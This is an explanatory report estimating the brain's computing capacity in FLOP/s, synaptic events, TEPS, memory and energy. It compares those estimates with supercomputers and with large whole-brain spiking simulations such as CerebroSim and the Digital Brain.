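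Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why modeling dendrites might add little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one FLOP and applying a nonlinear function takes ten. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP per step. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises this only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron cannot have more of these branches than inputs, so the total can rise at most about 11-fold. But this argument assumes that the program already processes every input at every step. If it computes only when an input spikes, updating hundreds of branches every millisecond could multiply the total by 100 or more.

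The strongest evidence for a high estimate came in 2020, when David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one large pyramidal cell. They needed seven layers to predict the cell's spikes to the millisecond, mostly because NMDA receptors make its response to inputs less predictable. Without NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network uses about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

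This result shows that a large network can copy the cell, but not that one is needed, and Beniaguev's team expected smaller ones might work. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, using a design whose slowly fading memories suit the way neurons work. If their program uses each parameter about once per millisecond, it needs roughly 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. That is a thousandth of what the earlier network needs, so most of the 2020 figure reflected an inefficient way of describing the cell.

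Even the lower figure probably overstates the computation needed for a whole brain, because it is calculated as if every neuron were a large pyramidal cell. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses. Applying the less demanding model only to the cortex's neurons, of which there are about 16 billion, gives 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, not far above the top of Carlsmith's range.

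These fits can't show how much detail the brain's abilities depend on. They copy a computer model of a cell, which may leave out something important, and they copy its spikes perhaps more precisely than a brain needs. A system can also take a supercomputer to predict without being able to do a supercomputer's work, as with a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, the case for a high estimate would be much stronger.

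### What recent work changes

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, the announcement of the report led by Max Schons, identifies memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors, "not raw processing power", as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Carlsmith assumed these resources would be plentiful. An exascale machine could therefore exceed a FLOP/s estimate for simulating a brain and still be unable to run the simulation in real time.

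Under the report's definition, a minimal emulation can use point neurons, which ignore the cell's branching shape, as long as it covers nearly all of the neurons and follows a real map of their synapses. By that standard, Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking-network level is detailed enough to start with. But researchers have little evidence about whether such a model would behave like a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they model connections well but have undergone only limited tests of behaviour. It identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

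### Which estimate to use

Carlsmith's central estimate and range are a reasonable default for task performance. Simulation has no sensible default until someone chooses the level of detail. The table gives the main options. Moravec and Kurzweil counted "calculations", which most people treat as roughly equal to FLOPs.

| Estimate | Question answered | Value (FLOP/s) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, overall | What is enough for task performance? | 10^15 more likely than not; under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required | Judgment based on all four methods |
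| Mechanistic method | What is enough for task performance? | 10^13–10^17 | Synaptic events, neuron models and learning |
| Moravec | What is enough for task performance? | 10^14 | Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled by weight |
| Networks that predict the retina's spikes | What is enough for task performance? | 10^16–10^20 | Cost of the networks, scaled up to the brain |
| Visual cortex | What is enough for task performance? | 10^13–3 × 10^17 | Cost of an image classifier, scaled up to the brain |
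| Limit method | What is the most that task performance could need? | 10^19–7 × 10^21 | 20 watts and Landauer's principle |
| Communication method | What is enough for task performance? | 10^14 or less; 10^16–3 × 10^17 | Comparison with a V100; comparison with eight supercomputers |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | What is the most that simulating a personality could need? | 10^19 | 10^16 synaptic events per second, 1,000 calculations each |
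| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | What does simulation at this level need? | 10^18 | Updates of every synapse at every time step |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | What does simulation at this level need? | 10^22 | Ion channels and voltages throughout each cell |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | What does simulation at this level need? | 10^25 | Chemical concentrations throughout each cell |
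| Networks that imitate one pyramidal cell | What does copying every neuron's spikes need? | 2 × 10^21 in 2020; about 2 × 10^18 in 2023 | Cost for one cell, multiplied by 10^11 |

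## Matching what each side counts

Multiplying 10^14 synapses by one spike per second gives 10^14 synaptic events per second. Some older estimates assumed near-maximum rates of 100 to 200 spikes per second, which give 10^16 to 2 × 10^16 events per second for the same number of synapses. These higher figures are roughly analogous to a supercomputer's peak performance, and the lower one to its sustained performance.

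### Average and maximum firing rates

A neuron can briefly fire more than 100 times per second. Each spike lasts about a millisecond and the cell must then recover, which limits most neurons to a few hundred spikes per second. The average rate is far lower. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) puts it at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second per neuron.

The brain's limited energy supply is the best evidence that its average firing rate is low. During a spike, charged atoms flow through the cell's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least about 4 × 10^-11 joules. If all 86 billion neurons fired one such spike per second, they would use 3.7 of the brain's 20 watts. At 100 spikes per second, they would use 370 watts. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells whose spikes probably use less energy, but even the cortex's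 16 billion neurons would need nearly 70 watts at that rate.

In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an energy budget for rodent grey matter and found that most of the energy used for signalling goes on spikes and their effects at synapses. Peter Lennie made a similar calculation for the human cortex in 2003. He concluded that the cortex has enough energy for its neurons to average only about 0.16 spikes per second, and estimated that perhaps fewer than 1% of them can be highly active at once. Both budgets rely heavily on measurements from animals, so Lennie's average could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but an average of 100 spikes per second would be more than 600 times higher.

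A brain estimate that uses the average firing rate should be compared with a machine's sustained performance, and one that uses the maximum rate with its theoretical peak. The table shows the effect of mixing the two. It assumes 10^14 synapses and 10 FLOP per synaptic event, which gives the common estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s at one spike per second.

| LineShine's rate | Brain at 1 spike per second (10^15 FLOP/s) | Brain at 200 spikes per second (2 × 10^17 FLOP/s) |
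|---|---|---|
| Sustained on HPCG, 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 22 brains | 0.1 brains |
| Theoretical peak, 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2,700 brains | 14 brains |

The matched pairs give 22 and 14 brains, while the mismatched pairs give 2,700 and 0.1. The matched results are close partly by luck, because LineShine runs HPCG at 0.8% of its peak and one spike per second is a similar fraction, 0.5%, of 200 spikes per second.

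Comparing the brain's average rate with a computer's sustained rate is the more useful option. LineShine can run near its peak for hours on HPL, but a brain could not supply the energy for every neuron to fire at its maximum rate, so a computer simulating the brain would never have to match that level of activity. It would still need some spare capacity to run in real time. If each group of nodes simulates one region of the brain, the whole simulation can run only as fast as the group handling the busiest region.

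### Converting synaptic events to FLOP

In the simplest simulation, a synaptic event takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's total input. To do this, the program reads the weight, the neuron's number and the old total, then writes the new total. At four bytes per value, it moves 16 bytes for one FLOP, or 0.06 FLOP per byte.

At that intensity, the bandwidth of LineShine's fast memory limits the machine to about 1.1 × 10^16 events per second, or 0.4% of its peak. The real limit is lower, because the synapses that need updating are scattered through memory and each read also fetches neighbouring data that the program may not need.

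One event can also take much more than one FLOP, depending on what the model includes:

| FLOP per event | What they pay for | Brain at 10^14 events per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding the weight to the neuron's input | 10^14 FLOP/s |
| 40 | Following the spike's effect over about 20 milliseconds (Sarpeshkar) | 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 200 | Carlsmith's upper allowances for the spike's effect and for learning | 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
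| 1,000 | Interactions between inputs in the dendrites (Kurzweil) | 10^17 FLOP/s |

The conversion also depends on how the program works. AI chips normally process every connection at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived. Suppose a program processes 10^14 synapses this way 1,000 times per second, with one multiplication and one addition per synapse at each step. It performs 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If neurons average one spike per second, only 10^14 synaptic events occur each second, so the program performs 2,000 FLOP per event, nearly all of them multiplying by zero and adding the result.

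### Hardware rated in synaptic operations

Engineers who build neuromorphic computers, which imitate the brain's networks of spiking neurons, often rate them in synaptic operations per second. One operation usually means processing one synaptic event, so the rating is directly comparable with the brain's rate of synaptic events.

Western Sydney University designed DeepSouth to perform up to 228 trillion synaptic operations per second. That equals 2.3 brains if the brain handles 10^14 events per second. With Grace's ranges for firing rates and synapse numbers, it equals between about a third of a brain and 13 brains. With the older figures of 10^16 to 2 × 10^16 events per second, it equals 1–2% of a brain. Comparing this design capacity with the brain's average assumes that the machine can sustain it.

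If a synaptic operation counted as one FLOP, DeepSouth's rating would be 0.23 petaFLOP/s, about a quarter of the 16-bit peak of a single H100 GPU. But at 16 bytes per synaptic event, an H100's memory could supply data for only about 0.2 trillion events per second, roughly a thousandth of DeepSouth's rating.

A machine can exceed the brain's rate of synaptic operations without being able to hold a network the size of a brain. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, is rated at 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, nearly four times the brain's 10^14. It holds up to 128 billion synapses, about 1/800 as many as the brain. To reach its rated speed, it would have to process each synapse about 3,000 times per second, whereas a synapse in the brain receives about one spike per second.

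### Memory

A program needs to store more than a weight for each synapse. It also has to record which neurons the synapse connects, which in a brain is determined by the wiring. If LineShine's nodes share 86 billion neurons equally, each node has about 3.8 million, and a three-byte number is enough to identify any one of them. Adding four bytes for the weight and one for the spike's travel time makes eight bytes per synapse, or 0.8 petabytes for 10^14 synapses.

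Dongarra lists 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory for each LineShine node. Across 22,680 nodes, that makes:

- fast memory: 22,680 × 64 GB = 1.45 petabytes, or 14.5 bytes per synapse
- slower memory: 22,680 × 512 GB = 11.6 petabytes, or 116 bytes per synapse

The network would therefore take up 55% of the fast memory. But with 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, the top of Grace's range, it would need 2.6 petabytes, and more than 40% of the network would have to go into slower memory. Learning can also increase the memory needed, because some models give each synapse several changing variables. At 32 bytes per synapse, even 10^14 synapses would need 3.2 petabytes.

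El Capitan has more fast memory for such a network than LineShine, although LineShine scores higher on HPL. El Capitan's 11,520 nodes have 512 gigabytes each, all of it fast, for a total of 5.9 petabytes, or 59 bytes per synapse. The 10 petabytes of weights that Izhikevich could not store would fit only in LineShine's slower memory.

A comparison must also consider memory capacity and bandwidth together. LineShine would take 4.4 milliseconds to read 0.8 petabytes from its fast memory, so a program that read every synapse in every one-millisecond step could not run in real time. At one spike per second, about one synapse in a thousand receives a spike in each millisecond, so a program that reads only those synapses avoids nearly all of this memory traffic.

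These totals apply to simulations that store every synapse. A program that only has to perform the brain's tasks might need far less memory. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 0.67 terabytes at one byte each, less than a thousandth of the memory the simulated network needs.

### Communication and TEPS

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. It is the unit of the Graph500 ranking, which began in 2010 because existing benchmarks were a poor guide to how well supercomputers handle data-intensive work.

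A graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). The benchmark program generates a random graph and picks 64 starting vertices. From each one, it visits the neighbouring vertices, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every vertex it can. The score is the number of edges in the part of the graph it reached, divided by the time taken. The program does almost no floating-point arithmetic, so its speed depends on memory and the network.

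AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counts each synaptic event as one traversed edge:

1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The fastest machine on the benchmark at the time, Sequoia in California, had reached 0.24 × 10^14. Grace concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

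The main argument for using TEPS is that communication may limit both brains and large computers. AI Impacts estimated from Lennie's energy budget that the brain spends at least 10% of its energy on communication. Spikes are also easier to count than the operations inside a neuron. But the brain's TEPS estimate uses the same synapse counts and firing rates as the FLOP/s estimates, so an error in those inputs would affect both kinds of estimate.

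The comparison also depends on several assumptions:

- Only signals between neurons count. Communication inside a neuron would raise the brain's figure.
- Following an edge does the same job as delivering a spike. A spike's timing may carry extra information, but one of the researchers expected this to change the result less than twofold.
- Synapses carry spikes at the same average rate as neurons fire. If neurons with many outgoing synapses fire more often than others, the brain's true figure is higher.
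- The difference in shape between the two networks does not matter much. Each vertex in the benchmark has about 32 links on average, compared with 3,600–6,400 for a neuron. Connections in the brain may also be more local than those in a random graph, which would make them easier for a computer to handle.

The fastest machines are now much faster than Sequoia. The table gives scores from Graph500's June 2025 list, along with a later record of 410 trillion TEPS that NVIDIA announced for the eos-dfw cluster in Texas. The last column shows each score divided by the low and high ends of the estimate for the brain.

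| Machine | Date of score | Trillion TEPS | Equivalent number of brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | November 2014 | 24 | 0.04–1.3 |
| Frontier | June 2025 | 30 | 0.05–1.6 |
| Aurora | June 2025 | 69 | 0.1–3.9 |
| Fugaku | June 2025 | 204 | 0.3–11 |
| eos-dfw | November 2025 | 410 | 0.6–23 |

In June 2026, LineShine entered the list in second place, between eos-dfw and Fugaku, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary from Japan's science ministry, MEXT. If those two machines' scores had not changed, LineShine scored between 204 and 410 trillion.

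In 2015, the best computer was at the very bottom of the brain's estimated range. The best score is now above most of that range, and about four times the brain's rate if synapses carry 10^14 spikes per second in total. It is still below the top of the range, so it is not certain that computers have passed the brain by this measure.

Exascale arithmetic contributed surprisingly little to TEPS scores. Frontier's HPL score is 83 times the 16.3 petaFLOP/s that MEXT gives for Sequoia, but its TEPS score in June 2025 was only 25% higher than Sequoia's. Software may explain part of the gap, since Fugaku's TEPS score nearly doubled after an earlier run on the whole machine reached 103 trillion. MEXT's table also puts Frontier third in November 2025, above a machine that had scored 115 trillion in June, which would mean that Frontier's score had risen about fourfold. But the same table leaves Frontier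 out of the top ten for June 2026, so it is probably wrong for one of those dates.

In its run, Fugaku searched a graph with about 1.4 × 10^14 edges, close to the number of synapses in a brain. At 204 trillion TEPS, each search took 0.7 seconds. A brain whose neurons average one spike per second would use each synapse about once per second.

This comparison is too favourable to the computer because the score counts all the edges, even though many of the fastest search programs can skip most of them. These programs stop checking a vertex's links once they find one that leads back to the part already searched, but a brain simulation has to deliver every spike to every synapse it reaches.

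The second difference is timing. A search of this kind typically needs only a dozen or so rounds of communication, so Fugaku would have tens of milliseconds for each. Spikes can reach nearby neurons in about a millisecond, so a real-time simulation may need a thousand or more rounds per second. Each round carries fewer messages, and network delays matter much more.

In 2015, matching the brain's TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour. AI Impacts expected that price to fall tenfold every four years and drop below $100 per hour between 2022 and 2029. The eos-dfw record used 8,192 H100 GPUs, which cost roughly $2.50 per hour each to rent in 2025. At that price, matching the brain would cost about $900 to $32,000 per hour. The price on this kind of machine has fallen about fivefold in ten years, whereas the forecast implied a fall of more than 300-fold.

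### Energy

The whole LineShine machine uses 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500, which is 2.1 million times the brain's 20 watts. Comparing their efficiency also requires knowing how much work each does with that power.

If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, LineShine does the work of 2,200 brains on HPL and uses about 960 times as much power as those brains would. At its HPCG rate, it does the work of 22 brains and uses about 96,000 times as much power as they would, assuming it draws the same power on both tests. The original ratio of two million applies only if the whole machine does the work of one brain.

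Comparing energy per signal avoids converting events into FLOP. A brain that handles 10^14 synaptic events per second on 20 watts uses 0.2 picojoules (2 × 10^-13 joules) per event. This attributes all of the brain's energy use to its synapses, including what its cells need to stay alive. In Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, the best computer achieved about 6.3 billion TEPS per watt on large graphs, or 160 picojoules per edge. By this measure, the brain is about 800 times as efficient. Using the range of 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain, it is between 140 and 5,000 times as efficient.

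Computers do better on small graphs. The leader in that category, a single machine named Tianhe-HNU, reached 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts, or 45 picojoules per edge. But its graph had only about a billion edges, roughly one for every hundred thousand synapses in the brain, which meant that much less data had to travel any distance.

The power figures for the brain and the supercomputer both leave out some of what keeps them running. The brain's figure excludes the rest of the body, which the brain depends on, and the whole body uses about 100 watts. Dongarra's power figure for LineShine covers the processors, memory and network but not cooling.

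The comparison can favour the computer when both sides do the same task. A person who writes about one token per second uses 20 joules of brain energy per token. Each of DeepSeek's eight-GPU servers generated about 14,800 tokens per second. If a server draws 10 kilowatts, a typical maximum for this kind, each token takes about 0.7 joules. This figure leaves out the energy for training the model and reading prompts, and a person's sentence may be worth more than the model's. Still, a computer can use far more energy than a brain per synaptic event and less energy per page of text.

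## Testing the comparison against brain simulations

At least two supercomputers have simulated networks of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Both simulations used less than 2% of their machine's peak performance. The one on LineShine sustained 1.1%, close to the 0.8% the machine reaches on the HPCG benchmark and far below its 80% on the HPL benchmark.

### One step of a spiking simulation

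Large simulations usually use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and advance in steps of 0.1 or 1 millisecond of biological time. In each step, the program updates every neuron, sends new spikes to the nodes that need them, and delivers them to the synapses.

Updating a neuron takes very little arithmetic. In the simplest version, the new voltage is:

new voltage = old voltage + (time step ÷ time constant) × (resting voltage − old voltage + input)

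The ratio in the first bracket never changes, so the update takes four FLOP. If the result is above the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. It reads the voltage and the input, writes the new voltage and clears the input, which moves 32 bytes in FP64. This stage therefore performs 0.125 FLOP per byte, and the fast memory of a LineShine node would limit it to 1 teraFLOP/s, or 0.8% of peak.

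Cache can raise that limit. With 86 billion neurons spread across 18,432 nodes, each node has about 4.7 million neurons. Two numbers per neuron take up 75 megabytes, which would fit in the node's 456 megabytes of cache. But the update contains no matrix multiplication, so it can't use the matrix units that account for LineShine's peak.

Sending spikes takes no floating-point arithmetic. A neuron may have thousands of synapses spread over many nodes, and sending a separate message to each synapse would overload the network. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a common solution. For each of its neurons, a process (a running copy of the program with its own share of the neurons) keeps a list of the other processes that contain the neuron's targets. When a neuron fires, the program sends one short entry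 to each process on that neuron's list. The receiving process looks up a local stand-in for the neuron and uses it to deliver the spike to the targets.

Delivering input takes only about one FLOP per synaptic event, so the program spends most of the time finding the data. The synapses of one sending neuron can be stored side by side in memory, but their target neurons are scattered. Memory typically supplies data in blocks of 64 bytes or more, so fetching one neuron's 8-byte input total can waste seven-eighths of the transfer. Signals also take different times to reach different neurons, so the program has to store each input under the time step when it is due.

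If two of a node's cores add to the same neuron's input at once, one of the additions could be lost. Many programs prevent this with locks that make one core wait for the other. A node also cannot finish a step until it has received every spike due in that step.

In *CORTEX*, a paper on a brain simulator for Fugaku, Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024) attribute the low arithmetic intensity to two kinds of sparsity. Sparsity in space means that each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the billions of others. Sparsity in time means that a spike takes effect a few steps after the neuron fires, with a delay that differs from synapse to synapse. They consider these varied delays the main reason for the low efficiency. They also say that a simulator looks better when its neurons have more complicated equations, since each node then does more arithmetic between messages. They therefore tested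 theirs on simple neurons, the harder case.

Measurements from a Chinese cluster show how little arithmetic each stage achieves. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, a model usually called the Digital Brain. The cluster's theoretical peak was 126 petaFLOP/s, or about 9 teraFLOP/s per GPU. These are the rates with neurons firing seven times per second on average:

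| Stage | Rate per GPU (gigaFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Updating voltages | 54.4 | 0.6% |
| Adding up spikes from the same GPU | 2.2 | 0.02% |
| Adding up spikes from other GPUs | 2.9 | 0.03% |
| Updating the state of the synapses | 72.6 | 0.8% |
| Calculating the current into each neuron | 150 | 1.7% |

Even the best stage used less than 2% of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity, and delivering spikes used a few ten-thousandths of it. These figures cover only the time the GPUs spent computing, so average use over the whole run must have been lower.

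### CerebroSim on LineShine

CerebroSim is the largest of these simulations by number of synapses. In the September 2026 run, Feng and colleagues used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes for 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s. Those nodes have a combined FP64 peak of:

18,432 × 120.6 teraFLOP/s = 2.22 exaFLOP/s

The program therefore ran at 1.1% of peak, or 1.33 teraFLOP/s per node, compared with 0.97 on HPCG. Predicting this rate from LineShine's HPCG score would have given an answer about 27% too low, while using its HPL score would have given one about 73 times too high.

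The model has about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion in the rest of the brain. The brain scans it is based on divide the brain into nearly 20,000 small volumes, called voxels.

The simulation runs as 294,912 processes, each sending spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message is only 357 bytes. If the network links need 8-kilobyte packets to approach full speed, sending these messages one at a time would use about 4.4% of the bandwidth.

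CerebroSim combines messages that are going the same way and passes them from node to node, sorting and regrouping them at each stop. It also uses the delays in the model, where a spike takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, though some take only one. The program sends urgent spikes first and the rest when the network has spare time. Compared with standard communication routines, this made the whole application 59% to 262% faster.

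CerebroSim avoids locks by dividing the receiving neurons among a node's threads, the streams of work that run on its cores. Each thread scans all the incoming spikes but updates only its own neurons, so two threads never write to the same place. The program also fetches the next synapses from memory while processing the current ones. Memory speed is still the main limit on spike delivery.

A simulation doesn't have to hold all 100 trillion synapses in memory at once. Feng and colleagues draw each synapse's target, weight and delay from a pseudo-random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting value. When a neuron fires, the program can recreate its synapses from that value, use them and then discard them. In a test on 144 nodes, a more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the original, and recreating the synapses cut it to 22%. Even with its memory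 savings, the whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes.

This method does extra arithmetic to save memory, which suits LineShine because it has ample arithmetic capacity but is short of memory. The generator runs on the matrix units, using their integer instructions. Feng and colleagues calculate that it could perform 1.732 × 10^18 operations per second across the machine. This theoretical rate is about 70 times the simulation's sustained FLOP/s, but it counts only the generator's integer operations and doesn't measure the speed of the brain model.

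### Why a program can scale well at 1% of peak

The whole-brain model ran 3.76 times as fast on 18,432 nodes as on 4,608, which is 94% of the ideal fourfold speedup. This strong-scaling efficiency compares the program only with itself and does not measure utilisation, the share of the nodes' arithmetic capacity that the program uses. A program that used only 1% of each node's capacity in both runs would have a strong-scaling efficiency of 100%.

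Another test shows this directly. Feng and colleagues enlarged the network in proportion to the machine, from 144 nodes to 18,432, which is called weak scaling. The sustained rate rose from 0.21 to 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or 116 times on 128 times as many nodes, for an efficiency of 91%. But the 144-node run was already at only 1.2% of peak. Nearly all the loss happens inside the node, and adding nodes hardly changes it. (Including start-up and shutdown, the weak-scaling efficiency was 77%.)

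Slow computation can help a program scale because it leaves more time to send messages in the background. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain on all 18,432 nodes, each node had too little computation to cover the time spent communicating, and efficiency fell to 71%. Each node had as many neurons as it would with the whole brain on 36,864 nodes, so a machine with twice as many nodes would probably run the full model less than twice as fast.

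### The missing real-time factor

A real-time factor is computing time divided by the biological time simulated. The text of the CerebroSim paper gives the computing time of the weak-scaling runs, between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, but not the biological time they covered, so a real-time factor can't be calculated from the text.

Without one, 24 petaFLOP/s cannot be the rate that a brain needs, or even the rate that this model needs to run at the speed of life. It is how fast LineShine worked through the calculation. Over about 2,900 seconds it performed roughly 7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the rate needed for real time is that total divided by the biological time:

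| If the run covered | Real-time factor | Rate needed for real time (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2,900 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 10 seconds | 290 | 7 × 10^18 |
| 100 seconds | 29 | 7 × 10^17 |
| 1,000 seconds | 2.9 | 7 × 10^16 |

The durations are only examples. They show that the same published rate is compatible with needs that differ a thousandfold.

### How slowly other brain simulations ran

Researchers have published real-time factors for several other large simulations. The figures for the macaque model come from Golosio and colleagues, and the rest from Lu and colleagues.

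| Model and machine | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Spikes per second | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical network, K computer (82,944 nodes) | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 0.1 ms | – | 2,482 |
| Layered cortex, K computer (63,504 nodes) | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 0.1 ms | 4 | 322 |
| IBM's Compass, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 1 ms | 8.1 | 388 |
| Digital Brain, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1 ms | 7 | 65 |
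| Digital Brain, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1 ms | 15 | 79 |
| Digital Brain, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1 ms | 30 | 119 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | – | – | 15 |

The first run used NEST, an open-source simulator. Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre said in *Ready for Exascale*, a news item from the German research alliance JARA, that NEST needed the entire main memory of the K computer to simulate about 1% of the brain's neurons. The nodes in that run had 16 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 1.3 petabytes, or 120 bytes per synapse. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would take 12 petabytes.

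The two K computer runs show that peak performance is a poor predictor of simulation speed. The layered cortex simulation had more than twice as many synapses and used fewer nodes, but ran nearly eight times as fast as the other. Its connections depended on the distance between neurons, which probably kept many spikes local. The two runs also used different simulation software.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of wiring more directly by building an artificial network in which each voxel connected to only two neighbours. It had the same number of neurons and synapses per neuron as their brain model, and ran on the same number of GPUs. It ran much faster than the brain model, although the arithmetic per neuron was the same.

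Real-time factors also depend on the time step. The Digital Brain computes 1,000 steps per simulated second, taking 65 milliseconds for each. The layered cortex simulation has 10,000 steps per simulated second, and the K computer took 32 milliseconds for each. The K computer, though older, was therefore about twice as fast per step, but its network was much smaller.

Raising the Digital Brain's firing rate more than fourfold, from 7 to 30 spikes per second, less than doubled the computing time. Extrapolating to one spike per second, a more realistic average for the brain, gives about 50 seconds of computing per biological second. Most of the computing time goes on work the program does at every step, whether or not neurons fire.

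### Checking the usual division against the Digital Brain

The Digital Brain is a better test of the brain comparison than CerebroSim because both its peak performance and its real-time factor are known. The cluster's peak is 126 times the common brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. However, it ran one brain-sized network of simple neurons at 1/65 of real-time speed, about 8,200 times slower than expected from that ratio.

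Part of the difference arises because the brain estimate is for the computation sufficient to perform the brain's tasks, not to simulate the brain. The rest comes from low utilisation. No stage of the simulation exceeded 150 gigaFLOP/s per GPU, so the whole cluster did at most 2.1 petaFLOP/s, a sixtieth of its peak. The model therefore took at most 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP per biological second, 137 times the 10^15 estimate. Multiplying 137 by 60 gives the 8,200-fold difference. The average rate must have been lower than the rate in the fastest stage, so the model needed fewer operations than this upper limit, and utilisation explains more of the difference.

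At its theoretical peak, the cluster could have performed 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP in about 1.1 seconds. Its arithmetic units were therefore fast enough to run the model in close to real time, or faster. Lu and colleagues likewise attribute the bottleneck to memory access, communication and memory size, not computation.

The cluster processes synaptic events at about a twentieth of the brain's rate. With 47.8 trillion synapses and a firing rate of seven spikes per second, each biological second contains 3.3 × 10^14 events. The cluster takes 65 seconds to simulate them, so it processes about 5 × 10^12 events per second, compared with the brain's 10^14. A firing rate of 30 spikes per second raises the fraction to about an eighth, because more of the work in each step goes to delivering spikes.

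### More detailed neurons

A team from Japan and the Allen Institute used Fugaku to simulate far fewer neurons in much more detail. According to Dueweke (2025), the team's model of a whole mouse cortex has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It divides each neuron's branches into many compartments and tracks the ion flow and voltage in each.

Feng and colleagues report that this simulation used 145,728 nodes and ran at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s. Fugaku's processors each have an FP64 peak of 3.072 teraFLOP/s at the clock rate that Lyu and colleagues assume, so the simulation ran at 1.6% of peak, or 1.5% using TOP500's higher peak. Modelling neurons in detail adds a lot of arithmetic, but utilisation in this case was still far below the levels that dense matrix programs reach.

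Each Fugaku node simulated only about 60 neurons, compared with 4.7 million on each LineShine node. If the arithmetic grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain simulated in the same detail as the mouse cortex would need about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 25 times LineShine's theoretical peak, just to match the mouse simulation's speed relative to real time. Neither Dueweke nor Feng and colleagues give a real-time factor for the mouse cortex, so the 7.31 petaFLOP/s has the same limitation as CerebroSim's rate and cannot be taken as the rate a mouse cortex needs.

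### The human cortex planned for JUPITER

Tangermann's article describes the Jülich team's network for JUPITER as having 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. These figures match a projection by Golosio and colleagues, a group that includes Diesmann, although the article could easily be read as describing a finished simulation. The group's largest actual run, on the Italian machine Leonardo, simulated 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. The projected network has 87 times as many neurons and 39 times as many synapses.

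The team ran only four processes to estimate what a larger machine could hold. Each built its own share of a much larger network, as if thousands of other processes were building the rest. This gives the memory and time needed to construct the network, but not the speed of the simulation, because no neuron fires.

The memory estimate looks plausible. Golosio and colleagues expect all of Leonardo to hold 3.5 × 10^13 synapses, which is about 25 bytes of GPU memory per synapse. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would need 2.5 petabytes, more than the roughly 2.3 petabytes on JUPITER's GPUs. A program that used slightly less memory per synapse could fit them. Unlike CerebroSim, it would store every synapse separately.

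Nobody appears to have published a completed run of the JUPITER model by December 2026. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, published that June, features a brain project on the supercomputer, but that project aims to map the brain at the scale of cells.

### What the models leave out

Feng and colleagues kept CerebroSim's synapses fixed because biologists do not know enough to set the rules of plasticity across the whole brain. Adding plasticity would also undo the main memory saving, because a program can recreate a synapse from a random number only if the synapse has not changed since the start. A network that learned would have to store each changed weight.

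CerebroSim's detailed wiring is also invented, because scans show roughly how strongly one voxel connects to another, but not which neuron connects to which. An average voxel in its cortex contains about 870,000 neurons. The largest wiring diagrams researchers have measured are much smaller than a human brain. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports a map of a male fruit fly with more than 166,000 neurons, about a fifth as many as in one average voxel.

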